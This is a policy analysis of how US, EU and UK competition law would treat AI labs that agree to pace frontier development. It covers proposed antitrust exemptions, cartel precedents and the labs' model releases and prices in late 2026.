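The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat competing AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most of the unnamed respondents in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance from antitrust agencies. One asked for "prompt (!) responses" to requests for business review letters, and warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards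 in the name of safety.

Another panellist disputed that existing law can sort good slowdowns from bad ones. To do that, an agency would have to weigh lost competition against greater safety, which the *Professional Engineers* decision may forbid. The panellist also feared that if enforcers accepted safety as a reason to suppress competition, other industries would ask them to accept other social goals. The same panellist still preferred guidance to a statute, because agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily when technology changes. A third panellist wanted direct regulation, arguing that the major developers had already proved they lacked the incentive to be safe.

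Lawmakers and some smaller technology companies also worried that a waiver would strengthen the largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they accept that the labs may need to talk about safety before the federal government acts. They disagree with the labs about who should set the terms of those talks.

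### Why the 2014 statement does not cover pace

Woodward referred to the agencies' 2014 statement on cyber threats. Enforcers usually worry about information exchanges because competitors who know each other's prices and plans can stop competing without making a formal promise. But a company that learns the signature of a malicious program can block the program without learning what its competitor will charge or sell next year.

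This reasoning depends on what the companies exchange and on whether each stays free to act as it likes afterwards. Suppose one lab warns another that a certain kind of prompt makes models explain how to build a weapon. That warning closely resembles the exchanges the agencies had in mind. If the lab adds that its next model, due in May, is much better at hacking, it has revealed a strategic plan. If it then offers to delay the model until September if the other lab delays its own, the two are negotiating over output.

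A pacing agreement would require labs to share their development plans and promise to limit their pace. The 2014 US antitrust statement on sharing cybersecurity information covered neither. The DOJ had set a similar limit in 2000, when it approved an exchange of security information organised by the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the electricity industry. It did so partly because participants promised not to discuss prices, purchasing or future product innovation.

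The agencies could write a new statement for AI, covering warnings about dangerous capabilities as well as cyber threats, but it could not make an otherwise illegal slowdown lawful. Mondaq compares this to an FTC statement of January 2025 on workers who organise to protect their pay and conditions, which interpreted an exemption that Congress had already written. An agency can interpret an exemption but cannot create one. Guidance also governs only the agencies' own actions. When customers or states sue, judges may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it.

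### The exemption in the defence bill

Members of Congress had drafted an exemption for an agreed slowdown before Amodei asked for a waiver. The House draft, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026), came from Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, in June. On 13 July Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, filed a very similar amendment to the annual defence bill. Its text is in the Congressional Record, cited here as *Senate Resolution 801* (2026) after an unrelated resolution at the top of the page.

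Both drafts would exempt competitors who exchange information or assistance in good faith to reduce certain AI security risks. They would also exempt exchanges meant to coordinate a delay or limit on the release, development or training of AI, if the companies first notified the Attorney General in writing. The House draft also requires notice to the FTC. The covered risks include help with biological or cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control and theft by hostile countries. They also include AI that improves itself in a way that could reasonably lead to one of the first three, so the drafts would cover the recursive self-improvement that worries Amodei.

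Labs that relied on the exemption would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of the exchange served another purpose. Customers could still sue, and the labs might have to go through much of a lawsuit before establishing the defence. The plaintiffs would surely quote Amodei's remark about gaining time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", although a commercial benefit can be a side effect of an agreement rather than its purpose.

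The drafts protect customers less well. Their ban on using the exemption for price-fixing, dividing markets or boycotts covers information sharing but not coordinated delay. The labs would have to notify the government but could then act immediately, without its approval. The notices would be exempt from public disclosure. The House draft sets no limit on the length of a delay and no expiry date for the exemption. It does let the Attorney General or the FTC ask a court to stop companies that act in bad faith or unreasonably restrict competition.

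The Defense Production Act of 1950 is stricter than the AI drafts. It lets competitors make voluntary agreements that help with national defence, and gives those who comply a defence in antitrust suits. But the Attorney General must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the purpose, and must publish that finding. The agreements expire after five years unless the government renews them. Similar conditions in the AI drafts would have made it much harder to use a safety pause as cover for a cartel.

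The Senate ordered the Schiff–Banks amendment "to lie on the table", which leaves it available for a later vote without adopting it. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, before negotiations. It is not publicly known whether the final law will include this exemption. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, reported that in late November lawmakers still hoped to pass the bill by the end of the year.

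Schiff and Banks also introduced a separate bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, on 23 July. They presented it as a way to help American labs defend themselves against Chinese espionage. Their announcement, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026), describes shared warnings and joint defences but does not mention coordinated delays. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee (wtfvote.us, *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws*, 2026), and its House companion went to the House Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 9914 (119th)*, 2026). If Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

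Supporters of the separate bill included Google, the Heritage Foundation and several AI safety groups. Gail Slater, who led the Antitrust Division until February 2026, thought its exemption was well crafted to limit the risk to competition, so former enforcers do not all agree. The Alliance for Secure AI also endorsed the bill, four months before it joined the nonprofits' lawsuit to freeze the labs' development. The two positions are compatible, since a group can want the labs to share warnings and also want a court to decide whether they must stop development.

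Sunny Gandhi of Encode argued that once companies can coordinate on threats without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". This argument works whether or not antitrust law has really deterred the labs, because the bill removes either a genuine fear or a pretext. But it is a reason to exempt warnings, which do customers little harm. An exemption for delays would need stronger evidence, because delays would harm customers if the labs' reasons for them were bad.

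### Five ways to allow cooperation

Labs that want to cooperate could seek protection from Congress, the agencies or an independent standards body, or ask the government to impose the limits itself. The table compares these options, using the June and July drafts as the example of an exemption.

| Instrument | What it could cover | Who supervises | How it ends | Protection from customers' lawsuits |
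|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory exemption | Shared warnings and agreed delays | The Attorney General, and the FTC under the House draft | Congress repeals it | Yes, if the labs prove good faith and purpose |
| Agency guidance | Types of cooperation that are already lawful | The agencies, through ordinary enforcement | The agencies withdraw it | None, though it may persuade a judge |
| Business review letter | One arrangement, as the labs describe it | The DOJ | The DOJ changes its position | None, though it may persuade a judge |
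| Standards body | Common tests and minimum safeguards | The body itself, under its own procedures | The body changes or drops the standard | Limited, and only for the body |
| Direct regulation | Anything Congress enacts, including a speed limit | An agency or a court | Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down | Little needed, because each lab is obeying the law |

A business review letter suits joint tests of unreleased models particularly well. Two labs could describe who would see the results, how they would separate testers from product teams, and when the project would end. The DOJ could object to one term without rejecting the rest. It could also change its mind later, as it did in 2020 when it revised its 2015 letter to the engineers' association IEEE on patents in technical standards.

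The DOJ can also act quickly. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, it promised to answer urgent requests within seven days. In July 2020 it told Eli Lilly and other drug companies that it did not intend to challenge their plan to share information about manufacturing antibody treatments. Labs could cite this as evidence that competitors may cooperate in an emergency. But the drug companies wanted to expand production, while labs asking to pause would be seeking approval to produce less.

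A standards body could reduce the need for private talks between labs. One of the Chamber's panellists thought such a body might handle safety within existing law, and Abbott wants the agencies to treat shared tests and safety standards as normally lawful. Under his proposal, standards would lose this protection if they excluded competitors without a technical reason, or if safety were a pretext for a cartel. But a standards body is a poor way to set a common pace for training, because if it told every member when to stop, a court could ask whether the members had used it to make an agreement they could not make directly.

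#### Direct regulation

The US government has already restricted models without giving the labs an exemption. In June 2026, it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its most advanced models. An executive order that month asked developers to submit new models for review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. Although the order was formally voluntary, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes it as going further than any earlier federal intervention in the AI industry.

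Regulation is the safest way to impose a common pace under antitrust law, because labs that obey an order are not conspiring, but the details depend on officials. Members of both parties raised questions about the legal basis for the export controls on Anthropic. Labs that fear arbitrary orders may prefer an agreement whose terms they write themselves, but customers may distrust it because the labs wrote the terms.

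Judging by their published terms, the bills in Congress would not limit the pace of AI development either. The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and undergo audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. A developer could meet all these duties and still train models as fast as it liked. Trahan's revised outline of the FRONTIER Act, published on 19 November, would generally let states enforce laws at least as protective as the federal one, which addresses a common objection to earlier drafts but not the pace of development.

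Asking for a law instead of an exemption also renews the accusation of regulatory capture. A lab that wants a common slowdown must choose between a private agreement, which exposes it to an antitrust suit, and a public rule that it helped shape. The public rule at least gives legislators and smaller competitors a chance to object before it takes effect.

### The FTC's consumer protection inquiry

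The FTC's investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies concerns risks to consumers, not a cartel. The agency opened it in the summer of 2026, before the subscribers sued, and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

Section 5 of the FTC Act, which the agency used against Valassis, contains a separate rule against unfair or deceptive practices that harm consumers. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the current inquiry as one into unfair or deceptive practices. A lab could violate that rule on its own, for instance by advertising safeguards it knew did not work.

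In October the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and planned to question the companies' top executives. The documents could also show what the labs said to each other about safety. But to pursue a cartel case, the FTC would need evidence that the companies had limited competition, and nothing it has announced suggests that it is looking for any.

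*DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (STL.News, 2026) reports that the DOJ guidance of 3 December 2026 tells prosecutors how to judge whether a company that builds or uses AI supervises it properly. This is not the collaboration guidance the labs are waiting for either.

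## How would European and British law treat the same agreements?

An exemption from Congress would protect the labs only in the United States. European Union competition law also applies to an agreement made in California if the companies carry it out in the EU or if it has substantial effects there, and a pause would affect European subscribers as much as American ones. The European Commission, which enforces that law, can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. For a lab with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $5 billion, fifty times the $100 million maximum that the Sherman Act sets for companies.

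### What Article 101 prohibits

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is Europe's counterpart to Section 1. It prohibits agreements that may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". The treaty therefore mentions technical development explicitly, while American lawyers have to argue about whether slower innovation amounts to lower output.

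If an agreement's object is to restrict competition, the Commission doesn't have to prove that the agreement harmed anyone. This resembles the American per se rule, except that the companies can still try to justify the agreement under Article 101(3).

The prohibition can apply to an agreement even when the parties have good intentions. Ireland's main beef processors agreed to cut the industry's capacity by about a quarter, with the companies that stayed paying those that left. A study that the Irish government helped to commission had recommended a smaller industry. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice held that the plan's object was to restrict competition, even if the processors also wanted to rescue an industry in crisis. They could still rely on the third paragraph, but they dropped that argument in 2011 before the Irish courts ruled on it.

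The Court has been more generous to some professional rules. In *Wouters* (2002) it accepted a Dutch ban on partnerships between lawyers and accountants because the ban protected lawyers' independence, an argument that is hard to reconcile with the American *Professional Engineers* ruling. But in a 2023 case about a breakaway football league, the Court held that this reasoning cannot justify an agreement whose object is to restrict competition. A lab that relied on *Wouters* to defend a pause would first have to persuade the Court that the pause did not have that object.

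Proving that competitors coordinated is also easier in Europe. Article 101 covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation, and the courts presume that competitors who exchange strategic information use it. Even public announcements can worry the Commission. In 2016 fourteen container shipping lines promised to change how they announced price increases, after the Commission objected that the announcements gave customers little information and might let the lines signal their plans to each other. A series of vague announcements about delayed models might raise the same concern, although Amodei's essay was of obvious interest to the public.

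Hua and Belfield (2021) were early in applying Article 101 to AI. In *AI & antitrust*, they examined fourteen forms of cooperation, some already possible and others meant for when AI was more advanced, and concluded that several could infringe it. The fourteen included helping a competitor in order to end a dangerous race, which OpenAI had promised in its 2018 charter to do in some circumstances. Much of this was hypothetical in spring 2021. Since then, the labs have tested each other's models and discussed slowing development, and the Commission has punished competitors for limiting a technology.

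### The carmakers who agreed not to clean better

On 8 July 2021 the Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had run a cartel in exhaust cleaning for diesel cars. The companies had held regular technical meetings about selective catalytic reduction, according to EU Reporter's *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning*. Selective catalytic reduction sprays a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. The more AdBlue a car uses, the cleaner its exhaust can be, but it needs a larger tank or more frequent refills.

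From June 2009 to October 2014, the carmakers let each other know that none of them would try to clean exhaust better than the law required. They also agreed on the sizes of AdBlue tanks and the distance a car should travel between refills. They did not fix prices or divide markets. The Commission nevertheless treated their conduct as a restriction by object, reasoning that it had removed uncertainty about each other's plans for a feature that mattered to buyers. Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition chief, said the carmakers had the technology to go beyond the legal standard but avoided competing on its full potential, in a statement quoted in Report's *European Commission fines 5 leading carmakers for 875M euros*.

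The European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, according to La Prensa Latina's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules*. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel (Competition Intelligence's *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning* (2021)). All three admitted their part and received a 10 per cent reduction for settling. The Commission took off a further 20 per cent because it had never before fined companies solely for restricting technical development. The DOJ had made a similar accusation against American carmakers in 1969, but that case ended without an admission.

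The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were acceptable: standardising the neck of the AdBlue tank, discussing quality standards for the fluid and developing dosing software together. Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel* concludes that competitors may cooperate on sustainability but may not use it as a cover for a cartel.

The decision makes it harder for competitors to defend an agreement on how good their products may be. The carmakers broke the law although every car they discussed could have met the emissions standard. Similarly, labs that agreed not to test their models more thoroughly than the EU's AI Act requires could be taking part in a cartel even if each complied fully with the Act. A cap on how capable models may become would also limit a feature that customers pay for. The labs could argue, as they might in the American carmakers' case,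 that they were limiting the danger rather than the safeguard, but European law considers that argument mainly under the third paragraph. Because the carmakers settled, the decision is less authoritative on this point than a court judgment would be.

In April 2025 the European Commission fined fifteen carmakers and their trade association about €458 million over an agreement about scrapped cars, and Britain's CMA imposed about £78 million in fines in a parallel case. Among other things, the carmakers had agreed not to advertise that their cars were more recyclable than the law required. An agreement among AI labs not to publicise better safety results would look much the same.

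### Standards that competitors may set

The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors leave much more room for minimum standards. A standard normally does not restrict competition if anyone interested can help write it, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and outsiders can use it on fair terms. Common tests for dangerous capabilities could meet these conditions if small developers and open-weight developers could take part. A body that only frontier labs may join would have more trouble meeting them. In *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, Huijts, a competition lawyer at Geradin Partners, similarly thinks carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be possible if they do not impede other companies' entry or growth.

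The guidelines also contain a "soft safe harbour" for sustainability standards. In addition to conditions like those above, companies must remain free to exceed the standard and may not exchange sensitive information that the standard doesn't need. The standard must also either avoid a significant increase in price or loss of quality, or involve companies that together have no more than 20 per cent of any affected market. The Commission's definition of sustainability includes human rights and resilient infrastructure, so a lab could try to bring AI safety under it. A common test might then qualify, but a pause would not, because it would stop the labs from going further and make their products worse than they would otherwise have been, and the leading labs together have far more than 20 per cent of business spending on AI.

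### An agreed pause under the four conditions

The third paragraph of Article 101 allows an agreement that the first would prohibit. The companies must prove that it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. It gives consumers a fair share of the resulting benefit.
3. It imposes no restrictions that are not indispensable to that benefit.
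4. It does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

The labs would argue that safety research is technical progress and that researchers need time to do it. The Commission expects benefits to be concrete and verifiable, so the labs would have to identify the research they expected to finish during the pause and explain why they could not finish it without one. Amodei's estimate that researchers would learn a great deal in a year or two partly supports their case, but it is a prediction.

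#### A fair share for consumers

A pause would harm the labs' customers, while a safer technology would benefit everybody. The Commission's guidelines count such "collective benefits" only to the extent that they reach the customers who bear the loss. Drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air, so their share of the benefit counts. People who buy sustainable cotton clothes usually live far from the fields where farmers use less water and fewer chemicals, so those benefits probably don't count.

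AI subscribers are more like the drivers, because a disaster would hurt them too. Suppose 50 million of the EU's 450 million residents subscribe to an AI service, and a pause costs each subscriber €40 in delayed improvements, or €2 billion in total. If the pause also cuts the chance of a disaster by 1 percentage point, and the disaster would cost each resident €2,000, the pause is worth €20 to each of them. The table shows this case and cases with a larger and a smaller benefit.

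| Benefit per resident | Benefit to subscribers | Benefit to all residents | Covers the loss if only subscribers count? | Covers the loss if everyone counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | €5 billion | €45 billion | Yes | Yes |
| €20 | €1 billion | €9 billion | No | Yes |
| €2 | €0.1 billion | €0.9 billion | No | No |

In the middle row, the pause is worth more than four times what it costs, yet it fails the Commission's test. The labs would also have to defend the 1 percentage point figure, and nobody can measure the chance of an AI disaster the way engineers can measure how much soot a fuel produces.

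#### Whether a pause is indispensable

The labs would have to show that no less restrictive arrangement would achieve the same safety. Outside evaluators, joint tests and published results all restrict competition less. The labs' best reply is that any lab that slowed down alone would fall behind the others. The guidelines call this problem a first-mover disadvantage and treat it as a possible reason for an agreement. Anthropic's remark about a unilateral pause could therefore help the company in Europe, even though it could hurt the company in an American court.

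An agreement is rarely indispensable if the law already requires the same result. Huijts points out that the AI Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before release, so the labs could argue that their agreement would fill a gap. They would still have to explain why filling it requires a pause when common rules for securing internal models might be enough. Here too, a delay tied to a defined test would be easier to defend than an open-ended one.

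#### Competition that remains

An agreement that covers a whole industry can meet the fourth condition if the companies still compete vigorously on something important. Labs that paused could compete on price, speed and reliability, and companies outside the agreement could keep improving their models. But those outsiders would weaken the case on the first and third conditions, because a pause that others ignore prevents less harm. A more complete pause would leave less competition, making the fourth condition harder to meet.

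### Who could approve a pause?

Companies could ask the European Commission for an individual exemption until 2004, but the labs would have to judge for themselves whether they met these conditions. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, concludes that Europe therefore has no equivalent of the waiver Amodei wants. She adds that the only soft safe harbour for competitors' standards covers sustainability. That is a little too pessimistic, because the guidelines also have ordinary rules on standards. The Commission can still give informal guidance on new questions. In April 2020 it wrote to an association of drug companies, reassuring them about cooperating to prevent shortages of hospital medicines. The Commission is now revising the regulation that ended individual exemptions, so the labs and their critics can ask for changes.

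Britain does have something like a waiver. The Competition Act 1998 prohibits restrictive agreements and allows exceptions on the same four conditions, but it also lets a minister exclude an agreement for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". Ministers did this in 2020 so that supermarkets could coordinate supplies during the pandemic. Taking part in some cartels is also a crime in Britain, punishable by up to five years in prison, unless the people involved publish the terms in the prescribed way before carrying them out. Publication would not protect their companies from fines.

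The CMA's 2023 guidance on environmental agreements takes the broader view of benefits in the table's last column only for agreements that fight climate change. It counts their benefits to all British consumers, including people who never buy the product. For other environmental agreements, the benefits must still compensate the product's own buyers. The CMA justified this difference by the exceptional scale of the climate threat.

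Someone who thinks AI could kill millions of people might reasonably ask for the same treatment, but the CMA would find it harder to check the claimed benefits. For climate agreements, it can use Britain's binding targets and official estimates of what a tonne of carbon dioxide costs society. Without a comparable measure for AI risk, labs could claim almost any benefit they liked. The CMA also invites companies to discuss green agreements with it in advance, and does not expect to fine those that follow its guidance. It could offer labs both of these even if it kept the stricter test.

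### Officials on the 2026 proposals

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, backed the idea of a slowdown on 16 September. She told the European Parliament that the EU would arrange talks with the major labs about how public authorities could support their efforts to "pace the frontier". She gave no date for the talks and named no companies, according to *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union address* (Stanciuc, 2026). As under American law, such encouragement would not protect the labs from Article 101, though a legal obligation generally would.

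Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, sounded more cautious. Two days before von der Leyen's speech, she called for regulation of AI and for competitive markets that avoid concentrating power, according to laSexta's *Teresa Ribera defiende regular la inteligencia artificial en la UE*. In New York on 17 September, she also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies, according to *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* (Perlman, 2026). If competition makes AI safer, as that headline summarizes her view, that undermines the labs' central argument for a pause. A legal limit on the pace of AI development could satisfy both von der Leyen and Ribera, because companies would still be free to compete within it.

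Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier was not aware of any contact between Anthropic and the Commission about the proposal, according to Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*. He said companies must comply with the EU's safety rules whether or not they slow down.

The CMA has made no known public comment on pacing. Its recent AI work has focused on agents that act for consumers, including the risk that competing companies' agents might collude, as National Law Review's *AI and Consumer Markets* describes. When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain on 24 November, the CMA (2026) issued a statement about consumer protection law.

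## How could one tell a safety agreement from a cartel?

American and European courts would both look closely at what the labs had agreed, but a safety agreement and a cartel can have exactly the same terms. In both, competitors promise each other to hold back, and each can profit by breaking the promise. Outsiders therefore have to look at the details of the restriction and at how the labs behave.

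### Why both kinds of agreement need policing

Suppose there are only two labs, and each must decide whether to race or slow down. The table shows each lab's gain, with lab A's first.

| | B races | B slows |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | 3, 3 | 7, 1 |
| **A slows** | 1, 7 | 5, 5 |

Suppose labs A and B each choose whether to race or slow down. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and 1 by slowing. If B slows, A gets 7 by racing and 5 by slowing. A does better by racing either way, and so does B, so both race and get 3 each. If both slowed, they would get 5 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses the term for AI labs' position.

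Appeals to the labs' conscience do not change these numbers. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with threats to humanity's survival, published a letter asking all labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead explains that none could be confident the others would follow.

Racing earns a lab 2 more than slowing, whatever the other lab does, so a fine of more than 2 for racing would make slowing the better choice. If an inspector caught only half of the cheating, the fine would have to exceed 4. Labs that expect to deal with each other for years might not need a fine, because a lab that cheated would gain 2 once and then lose 2 in every later round after the other lab went back to racing. That threat would not deter cheating if one round of racing could win the whole contest, as the race model with many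 teams assumes.

None of this depends on why the labs want to slow down. Each lab's payoff of 5 might come from having fewer accidents, or from spending less on training while customers keep paying the same fee. A cartel would need the same inspector and fines as a safety agreement. Investigators who found an inspector and fines would know that the labs' agreement was serious, but not whether it was a safety agreement or a cartel.

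### Counting everybody else

The game leaves out everyone except the labs. Suppose that when both labs slow down, users lose 10 from delayed improvements and the labs gain 2 each, so society loses 6 overall. Suppose also that racing can cause an accident in which the public would lose 1,000. Each percentage point of risk removed is then worth 10, so slowing down benefits society if it cuts the risk by more than 0.6 percentage points. A cut of 0.1 points would leave society 5 worse off, and a cut of 2 points would leave it 14 better off.

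The labs gain 4 in all of these cases, so outsiders cannot tell from their enthusiasm for an agreement which case is the real one. The units are invented, and US courts have not done this kind of calculation since the *Professional Engineers* ruling. But the calculation does show that a cartel profits from what users lose, whereas labs that wanted safety would try to reduce the risk with as little loss to users as possible.

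### Six tests

Labs with these different aims should write different terms and behave differently afterwards.

| Question | More like a safety agreement | More like a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| What does the limit cover? | Dangerous capabilities and the training that produces them | Products generally, including harmless improvements |
| Can newcomers join? | Yes, on the terms that bind everyone else | No, or only on terms that suit the founders |
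| Who checks compliance? | Someone independent, who also reports to the public or a regulator | The members, or someone who reports only to them |
| What happens to prices? | They follow costs | They rise, or stay put while costs fall |
| Does a lab bear costs when nobody else does? | Sometimes | Only if it expects the others to follow |
| When does the limit end? | When someone has dealt with the danger | When it stops paying |

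The most telling behaviour is when a lab slows down while its competitors race. In the game, this earns the lab 1 instead of 3, so a lab that cared only about those payoffs would never do it. A lab that feared its own model might, because an accident could cost it more than the lost sales. Its motive could still be selfish, since it might be afraid of lawsuits, so slowing down unilaterally is stronger evidence against a cartel than evidence of public spirit.

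Prices are a weaker test. Labs could agree to improve their models slowly without changing the monthly fee, as the subscribers allege. Honest safety work can also make AI more expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring a model as it runs adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run it.

Whether an agreement binds newcomers is also weak evidence, since labs would want that whether they were pursuing safety or limiting competition. A better test is whether a newcomer that meets the safety terms may then compete freely. The terms for ending an agreement may also help distinguish the two. Anthropic wrote in June, in a passage Felstead quotes, that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A cartel could publish such terms too, but would find it awkward to continue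 once its stated reason no longer applied.

Labs with no agreement would also pass most of these tests, so passing may mean only that each lab is acting alone.

### Releases and prices after 12 September

The subscribers say the labs mostly reached their agreement on 12 September. Ten days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, its mid-priced and cheap models, for at most half the price of their predecessors (Franzen, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, according to its list of releases. On 7 October Anthropic launched a small model that costs about 75 per cent less to run than the one it replaced (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, 2026).

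The most capable models on general sale became cheaper too. On 9 November Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and cut the price of a million input tokens from $10 to $8. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, started at $10, so Fable became the cheaper of the two, as Goel noted in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*. Infostart's *Még egy nagyot gurított az Anthropic a tőzsdei megmérettetése előtt* (2026) observed that Anthropic had not launched models of this class since Amodei called for a slowdown. Eight days later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 for input and $40 for output (Exame, *GPT-6.2 Astra e Sol*, 2026), the same prices Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2.

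The prices are identical because Anthropic undercut OpenAI and OpenAI then lowered its price to match. A price cartel would have had more reason to keep both models at $10.

OpenAI also advertised its new model by comparing it favourably with Anthropic's. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at about 5 per cent of the estimated cost per task. The comparison may favour OpenAI, since OpenAI ran Fable, but not Astra, at maximum effort, and the two scores cover slightly different tasks. Even so, a company that had agreed to compete less would have little reason to publish it.

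The subscribers can point out that these price cuts went to customers who pay by the token. Exame reports that OpenAI did not announce a lower price for ChatGPT subscriptions. Paying subscribers did get the new models, however, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says they can do more work within their usage limits because the models need fewer tokens. If so, subscribers are getting more for the same fee.

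A comparison of prices before and after 12 September should also account for changes planned earlier. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), published on 30 June, set an introductory price of $2 per million input tokens and announced that it would rise to $3 after 31 August. That increase should not be attributed to the alleged agreement, because it was decided more than two months earlier.

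The autumn's launches do not rule out an agreement on pace. The labs had probably done much of the training for these models before 12 September, and no outsider knows how many models they would otherwise have released. The subscribers can argue that a slowdown will affect the 2027 models, though the labs can deny that there is one. It is much harder to argue that a cartel was already holding back products or propping up prices.

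### What the labs held back

Some of the labs' restrictions cover particular dangers. As before, Anthropic put safeguards on hacking and biology in Fable 5.2, the model it sold to everyone, and kept Mythos 5.2 for approved organisations. Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 unnecessarily blocks about 55 per cent fewer requests than the previous version. A lab that wanted to sell a worse product would be unlikely to work on narrowing its restrictions. OpenAI was less precise with GPT-6.2, restricting more of the riskiest hacking requests, and Exame reports that it admitted this may also hinder legitimate research and testing.

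The labs' calls for a slowdown, however, are mainly about AI that improves itself. According to Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has both rated "High" for this ability and released outside the company. OpenAI may have judged its safeguards good enough, and a "High" rating does not mean the model can build its successor unaided. Still, if the labs secretly agreed to limit this danger, the agreement did not stop OpenAI from selling the model.

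OpenAI held back a whole model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it holds back such models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and acknowledges that its requirements "slow the pace of model releases". Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the motive was safety or restricting output, because a lab's flagship is likely to be both its most dangerous product and its most expensive one. OpenAI kept selling its cheaper GPT-6.1 models, which is consistent with either motive.

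Anthropic's behaviour during the delay is more informative. It launched Fable 5.2 at a lower price eight days before OpenAI had a new flagship to sell. This is evidence that the two companies had not promised each other to slow down.

Nobody can yet say whether newcomers could join an agreement, because there are no published terms. But they can evidently compete without one. Microsoft, which the subscribers did not sue, presented its own programming models in the week GPT-6.2 came out and offered them at promotional prices, according to Exame. If four labs held back, they would leave room for companies like Microsoft.

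### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI began slowing down before Amodei published his essay. Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face in July, it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It later added that it had held back some larger runs for future versions of Astra for more than two weeks.

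Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns. OpenAI seems to have lost ground as a result. When GPT-6 Astra launched on 3 September, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) remarked that OpenAI's releases had fallen behind the pace of its rivals and of open-weight developers. The game predicts this for a lab that slows alone, although OpenAI is the main source for how much the pauses hurt it.

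The subscribers could argue that the summer pauses fit their account because the labs began to coordinate in July, when employees of several companies signed their joint statement. Axios reported that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, so the company was more involved than its employees' individual signatures suggest. But OpenAI had a simpler reason to stop, which was that it needed to repair its own systems after the attack, whatever its competitors did.

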